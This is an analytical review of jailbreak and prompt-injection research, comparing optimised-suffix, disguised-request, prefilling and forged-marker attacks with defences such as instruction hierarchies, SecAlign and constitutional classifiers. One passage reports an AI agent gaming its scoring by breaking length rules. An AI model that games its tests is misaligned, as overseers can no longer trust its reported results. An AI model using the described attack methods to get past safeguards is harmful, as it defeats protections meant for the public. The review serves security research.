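The gains over PAIR are impressive, but the baseline and the combination differ in more than the added text. For PAIR alone, Ahmed and colleagues used prompts that another team had already generated. For the combination, they ran a new search against each target, with many attempts per request, and stopped when Llama Guard called a reply unsafe. Llama Guard was also one of the two judges used to measure success. A new PAIR search without the optimised text might also have raised success considerably. Even with these advantages, the combination did worse than PAIR alone on Llama-2-7B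 under SORRY-Bench's judge, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently" raised success is wrong.

Adding the optimised text to WordGame changed attack success by at most a point or two in either direction. Ahmed and colleagues offer a convincing reason. The models nearly always started their replies by working through the puzzle, while GCG was searching for text that would make them start by agreeing to the request.

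### Transfer to GPT-4

GCG needs a model's internal gradients, which the companies behind closed models don't give out. An attacker has to find a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers. Zou and colleagues tried this in 2023 with suffixes optimised on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another open model. They also joined three suffixes into one long string, and separately counted how often at least one of the available strings worked, including the long one:

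| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Joining the suffixes into one string greatly raised attack success on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. According to Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 often couldn't understand the request with the long string attached, so it asked for clarification. Trying the suffixes separately, and counting a success if any of them worked, did better on every model, as expected. The PaLM 2 figures are also based on up to eight replies per prompt.

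"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggests that transfer to the GPT models worked so well because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. If so, a suffix transfers best between related models, and success on GPT-4 is weak evidence of success on other closed models.

Zhang and colleagues tested EnJa on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2024, using suffixes from Llama-2-7B. They wrote several disguised versions of each request, paired each version with one or two suffixes, and counted a success if any pairing worked. The last column shows what GPT-4's rate would be if each further batch of five attempts succeeded independently of the first:

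| Disguised versions | Suffixes | Attempts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 88% | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 96% | 36% | 56% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 96% | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 96% | 56% | 81% |

Five attempts all fail on 66% of requests. If four such batches were independent, all of them would fail on 0.66⁴, or 19%, of requests, and the attack would succeed on 81%. The actual success rate over the 20 attempts is 56%, because the extra attempts often succeed on requests where an earlier attempt had already worked, while some requests fail every time.

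The headline 56% also overstates how often a single prompt works. In the run with five attempts, the prompts together succeeded on 34% of requests, so the average prompt must have worked on between about 7% (a fifth of 34%) and 34% of them.

Trying a second suffix made the attack succeed on one more request out of 50 when there were five disguised versions, and on six more when there were ten. Either gain might come just from having another try. Zhang and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely token each time, so repeating a prompt would normally give the same reply, but any change to the suffix could change it. They didn't send GPT-4 the disguised requests with no suffix or a random one, so we can't tell whether optimising the suffixes on Llama-2-7B helped against GPT-4 at all.

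### Transfer to newer models

In more recent results, optimised text has mostly transferred poorly to other models. Hofer and colleagues optimised text around an injected instruction on Qwen3-4B, kept the cases in which it worked, and tried the same text on seven other models. It hijacked Qwen3-32B 25 to 36% of the time and two much larger Qwen3 models 22 to 30% of the time. It worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, text optimised for one task worked 1.9% of the time, but text optimised for many tasks worked 7.7% of the time.

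In the same study, TAP, an attack that uses readable text, did better. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once. It needs only a model's replies, so Hofer and colleagues could run it directly on GPT-5, where it succeeded in just under 5% of attempts. Over repeated attempts, its general-purpose version worked at least once in 30% of the test cases.

*SlotGCG* (2026) reports contrary results. Its method spreads the optimised tokens through the request instead of putting them all at the end. It reports that tokens found on Vicuna-7B succeeded on most of the 388 requests that Zou and colleagues had used to test transfer, and that they transferred strongly to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

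The two studies differ in their target models and in what counts as success. *SlotGCG* tested jailbreaks, which need only a harmful reply, while an injected agent has to call the right tool with the right details. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out transfer to closed models, but the failures on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest it is unlikely. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may be easier or harder to attack.

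Optimising a suffix for longer doesn't necessarily help. Zou and colleagues saw transfer to closed models improve during the first half of a search and then decline, while the loss on the open models kept falling or levelled off. *AnchorRep* (2026) similarly found that suffixes that had failed to reach a low loss on one request worked on others 71.3% of the time, and the most general suffix was one of these failures. This is probably because a long search overfits to the quirks of one request or model, while a shorter one finds a cruder suffix that works more widely.

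*AnchorRep* also reports that suffixes from a very short search worked on new requests 30% of the time on Mistral-7B. This is less striking given how often Mistral models answer harmful requests without a suffix. Jiang and colleagues got harmful replies from a Mistral model for 22.9% of plain requests, and in Zhang and Wei's tests Mistral-7B answered 42.5% of plain requests without a refusal phrase.

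### AI agents that improve the search

In *Claudini* (March 2026, revised June 2026), researchers had AI agents design better methods of searching for suffixes. They gave each agent a library of more than 30 published methods, their results, and a program that tested new methods with a fixed amount of computing. For about 100 rounds, the agent wrote a new search program to generate suffixes, looked at the program's score and tried again.

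One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful message as safe. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, developed their methods with one harmful request, and the researchers tested those methods on 40 others. The best published method got 47.5% of the messages through. The agents' best methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% through.

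Those two rates are probably a little high, because the researchers report whichever version in each run scored best on the 40 test requests. But the gap is too large for this selection to explain fully, and it appeared in both runs, which used quite different methods. Getting past the screen is only part of a jailbreak, since the chatbot behind it may still refuse.

Overfitting occurs here too. The best published method reached a loss of 0.02 on the request used for the search, but 0.91 on new requests. The agents' best method had a higher loss on the search request (0.13) but a much lower loss on new ones (0.23).

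In another experiment, the agents developed methods for a harmless problem, making small open models print random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used those methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The attack had to make the model print one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The agents had not worked on this model or this attack task before. The attack succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older method after automatic tuning.

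Most of the agents' progress came from merging parts of published methods and tuning their settings. Their few original additions were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 on the random sequences when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. In one run, after it stopped finding real improvements, it started to game the test, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. The score on the training request improved, but success on new requests did not.

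The gains matter for anyone who judges a model's safety by how well it resists GCG, because an agent may be able to build a stronger attack from existing ideas in a few days. They don't yet extend the threat to closed models, because the methods the agents found need the target model's gradients.

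## Defences against combined attacks

A combined attack on a hosted model has to get through several layers. The interface limits what a customer can send, the tokenizer turns the text into token ids, and the model's training affects whether it complies. Some companies also run separate classifiers that check the request and the reply. Someone who downloads an open model faces only the training, because they control everything else.

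### What the interface accepts

Most chat services add the chat template's markers themselves, so attackers can't remove them, as the strongest ChatBug combinations on Llama 2 required. Markers that users type can still become reserved token ids unless the tokenizer prevents it.

Some services also let customers prefill a response by putting an assistant message at the end of the conversation, so an attacker doesn't need to forge one. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling as a way to skip introductions, enforce a data format or keep a character consistent in role-play.

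Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request uses prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Claude Opus 4.7 requires the conversation to end with a user message, according to an error message that a user of the data platform Databricks posted in the forum thread *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*.

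OpenAI has also declined to offer prefilling. One of its engineers told developers on its forum that the feature would be very useful but could get around safety measures, according to the security company Trend Micro. Other providers do offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows developers how to start a reply so that the model writes only Python code, and Huawei Cloud documentation updated in August 2026 describes the same feature.

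Kien Do, a developer at Trend Micro, tried a prefilled agreement on 11 models from four providers. The interface blocked it for three of them, and all the others were at least partly vulnerable. The highest success rate was only 15.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a prefilled agreement is often not enough on its own.

An attacker can also invent earlier turns in which the assistant has already complied with similar requests. Claude Fable 5.2 has a check that limits one version of this attack. Its replies come with blocks of reasoning, which the developer sends back with the next message. The request fails if the developer has since changed the system message, the list of tools or an earlier turn, so a developer can't attach the model's genuine reasoning to a rewritten conversation. But the fix given in the error message is to remove the block, so the check doesn't seem to prevent an invented history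 that contains no reasoning.

On some models, Anthropic also lets developers place system messages between the turns of a conversation. Developers can then add new instructions without writing them into a user's message, where an attacker could imitate them.

Interface restrictions do not stop disguised requests, appeals to authority or optimised suffixes, because all of these can fit into one ordinary user message.

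### Training a model to rank its inputs

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions from a lower-ranked source when they fit with those from a higher-ranked one, and otherwise to ignore them. For example, if a developer's system message tells a travel assistant to compare hotels by price, and a web page it reads contains an instruction to recommend one particular hotel, the assistant should ignore the web page's instruction.

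The instruction hierarchy can stop the parts of a combined attack that tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a new persona. It helps less when the attacker forges a message's role. If the model accepts a forged system message as genuine, training it to obey system messages makes the attack stronger.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", combines a filter with training to defend against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues (2024) put the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved tokens, and filtered those tokens out of the data to remove forged markers. To deal with instructions in plain words, they trained the model on examples with instructions planted in the data, where the correct answer followed only the developer's instruction. Like other filters, the one in StruQ damages legitimate text that contains markers.

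SecAlign (2025), from an overlapping team, also trains the model on the wrong answer. For each prompt x with a planted instruction, it uses a reply y⁺ that does the intended task and a reply y⁻ that follows the planted instruction. Training minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the good reply twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the term in brackets is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

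Meta SecAlign applies this method to Llama models and adds a separate role for untrusted data. Its weights are public. It resists ordinary injections, but not the gradient-based attacks that AI agents designed in *Claudini*.

StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in data, so they don't directly address jailbreaks, where the request comes from the user. Developers train models to refuse known jailbreaks, as Jiang and colleagues did for ChatBug, but this training may not protect against new ones.

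### Marking every token as instruction or data

A chat template marks only the boundaries of a turn, and the model has to remember which side of a boundary each word is on. Two methods put the information into every token instead. Instructional Segment Embedding, or ISE (Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds a learned vector to each token's own vector, and the added vector depends on whether the token belongs to, say, the system message or the data:

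input vector = token vector + segment vector

ASIDE (Zverev and colleagues, 2026) rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, by splitting its numbers into pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "recommend" therefore has one vector in an instruction and a different one in a web page. With either method, the vector of a forged marker in the data still identifies it as data, even if the tokenizer gives the marker the reserved id.

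Yang and colleagues compared both methods with a model that had neither. The three models had the same base and the same instruction tuning. Each was tested with standard tokenization and with nameless tokenization, which keeps typed text from producing reserved ids:

| | No separation | With nameless | ISE | With nameless | ASIDE | With nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 85.5% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
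| ASR, plain instruction | 7.4% | 7.4% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, misspelled markers | 74.0% | 74.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ASR, forged user turn | 61.1% | 60.8% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ASR, forged system turn | 98.0% | 66.6% | 20.6% | 63.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ASIDE, accuracy fell by 11.4 points and nameless tokenization had nothing to add. Yang and colleagues draw both conclusions about such training in general, but they are true only of ASIDE. ISE lowered accuracy by one point, and nameless tokenization still had large effects on that model. It nearly eliminated the success of the forged user turn but tripled that of the forged system turn, much as it had on Llama-3.1-8B. ISE also doubled the success of a plain instruction.

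ASIDE gives strong protection, but the model gets a quarter of easy text tasks wrong, which would make it hard to use in a product. The comparison covers only one base model and doesn't include StruQ or SecAlign, so it's still unclear how much separating instructions from data reduces accuracy in general.

Combining two defences worked well in one case. On Qwen3.8-27B, forged tool results succeeded 53.4% of the time when the only defence was Yang and colleagues' warning to treat the user's message as data, and 0.7% of the time when nameless tokenization was added.

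### Classifiers that read the request and the reply

A classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs can block a jailbreak even if the model would comply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained two at Anthropic, one for requests and one for replies. They started from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

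A model without safety training wrote example requests and replies for each item on the list. The researchers translated and reworded these examples and put them into known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several jailbreaks. They also added harmless text to teach the classifiers what to let through.

After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the server stops the reply. An affirmative opening gives the attacker no lasting advantage, because the classifier keeps checking as the reply continues.

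Checking the reply also avoids having to recognise a disguised request. An attacker might hide a question about a card trick in a story, forge the start of an answer and add an optimised suffix, but if the attack works, the reply still has to explain the trick. A classifier that receives only the reply isn't exposed to any of these techniques, so it doesn't matter how many the attacker combined.

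The argument fails if the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer. A model could explain the trick as gardening advice, with plants standing for cards, which would look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a coded reply like this.

### Results and costs of the first system

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak produced answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

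The attackers who got furthest mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long replies that happened to mention many of the points on the grader's list. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

They then replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% with no protection, 14% with safety training, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The classifiers reduced the rate far more than safety training did. The rate was low even without protection, probably because attackers had already changed many of the questions to get past the classifiers.

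The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of prepared jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

Those prepared jailbreaks directly test combined attacks, because Sharma and colleagues built them by chaining simple techniques, as Doumbouya and colleagues had done in *h4rm3l*. Some of these techniques were absent from the training data. But the attacks were fixed in advance. People spent thousands of hours testing the prototype with the 44% refusal rate, but the practical version was not tested in this way.

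### Reading the reply together with the request

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around the first design. Attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text for the model to reassemble, or had the model disguise its reply.

Both kinds of attack can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply, its score fell to 32.3% and 49.0%, which are relative drops (the "jailbreak tax") of 56% and 34%. Cunningham and colleagues think attackers could probably find versions that reduce accuracy less.

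Their solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the request along with the reply and scores the reply as the model writes it. In the card trick example, its input would include both the arrangement about plants and the gardening advice. This makes it harder for a disguised reply to get through, but the classifier also reads the attacker's text, so it is no longer independent of the input.

Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, so the final system starts with a linear probe. The probe multiplies the guarded model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the result, which costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the activations. If the score is high, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score is

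z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. Together they did better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's. A combined attack has to produce text that the classifier wrongly classifies as harmless, while keeping the model's internal state from triggering the probe.

In each round of testing, attackers tried to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five:

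| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, and the final system refused only about one request in 2,000 when the researchers ran it silently on a month of real traffic. The evidence on security is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, but the questions, rewards and guarded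 models also changed between rounds.

Classifiers of this kind cover only the topics on their list, which here were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are still in use. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers. Developers can opt to have some declined requests retried automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which makes a mistaken refusal less of a problem for an honest user.

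### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks because those attacks were designed for other targets. When *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) let attackers adapt to each defence, many defences that had performed well against fixed attacks failed.

Nobody in Cunningham and colleagues' paid programme found a jailbreak that made the two-classifier system answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Results from one group of attackers, even over hundreds of thousands of attempts, may therefore not predict what a better-equipped group will achieve.

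Tests also need to cover the software around the defence. One attacker in the first Anthropic programme seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply.

For the same reason, developers who test forged markers should record the token ids that reach the model. Zhan and colleagues showed that the same text can be a much stronger attack when its markers are encoded as reserved ids than when they are encoded as ordinary tokens. If developers log only the text, the model may look safe just because the test software split the markers.

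Tests should also include combined attacks, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend in *AI Security Leaderboard*. For FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, they tested combinations of 67 techniques, including ways to frame a request, false claims of authority, invented earlier turns, encodings and follow-up messages. There are over 100 million valid combinations, so they drew 1,000 at random and an experienced tester chose another 500. They used at most one encoding or similar transformation per prompt, because chains of them tend to produce text that a model can't read.

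Timm and colleagues used the random sample to measure what each technique adds on average, which is rarely done. They compared the success rates of combinations with and without each technique. Some techniques helped consistently, while others made little difference or lowered the success rate. The expert's combinations did much better mainly because they concentrated on a few techniques that work. This supports choosing techniques carefully over adding more of them, though they didn't test whether a combination beats trying its techniques separately.

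Random combinations can also find weak points with little effort. Across ten pairings of a model with a field of harmful requests, the success rates of random and expert attacks followed nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93).

### Uneven protection in 2026

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model, through DeepSeek's own service. It refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three simple attacks then succeeded on 98 to 100% of requests in every field:

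| Attack | What the attacker controls | Time to prepare | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that simulates a test mode | User message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| An invented user with special authority | User and system messages | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A fake safety assessment at the start of the reply | User and system messages, prefilled reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Removing prefilled replies would have blocked only the last attack, which was no more successful than the others. The public jailbreak was written for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. According to Struppek and colleagues, the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so a jailbreak tax offers little protection here. Because anyone can download the weights, DeepSeek can't repair the copies that people already have.

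Timm and colleagues tested closed models in June and July 2026. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks. The cost in the last column is their estimate for an attacker who tries random combinations with their tools, and the figure for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

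| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert combinations that worked (of 500) | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The summary describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every field. The full report doesn't support that, because a jailbreak needed to work in only one field to count, and none of the 1,500 combinations was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

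The difference between the two pairs of models is too large for judging errors to explain. But the judges missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified, while wrongly accepting 2.3% of failures. At those rates, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would be expected to score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the zeros for Claude and GPT don't rule out jailbreaks that work on most requests.

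The zeros also come only from fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust a prompt in response to the target's replies, although they consider these particularly effective against well-defended models. They attribute the strength of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences. That is plausible, but an outside test of the whole service can't show how much each layer contributes.

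Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert combinations that were universal for biology fell from 10 to 0, but it stayed about the same or rose in the other four fields. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests of many systems, Davies likewise found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Every system Davies discussed was eventually jailbroken, but the time needed to jailbreak some of them rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.
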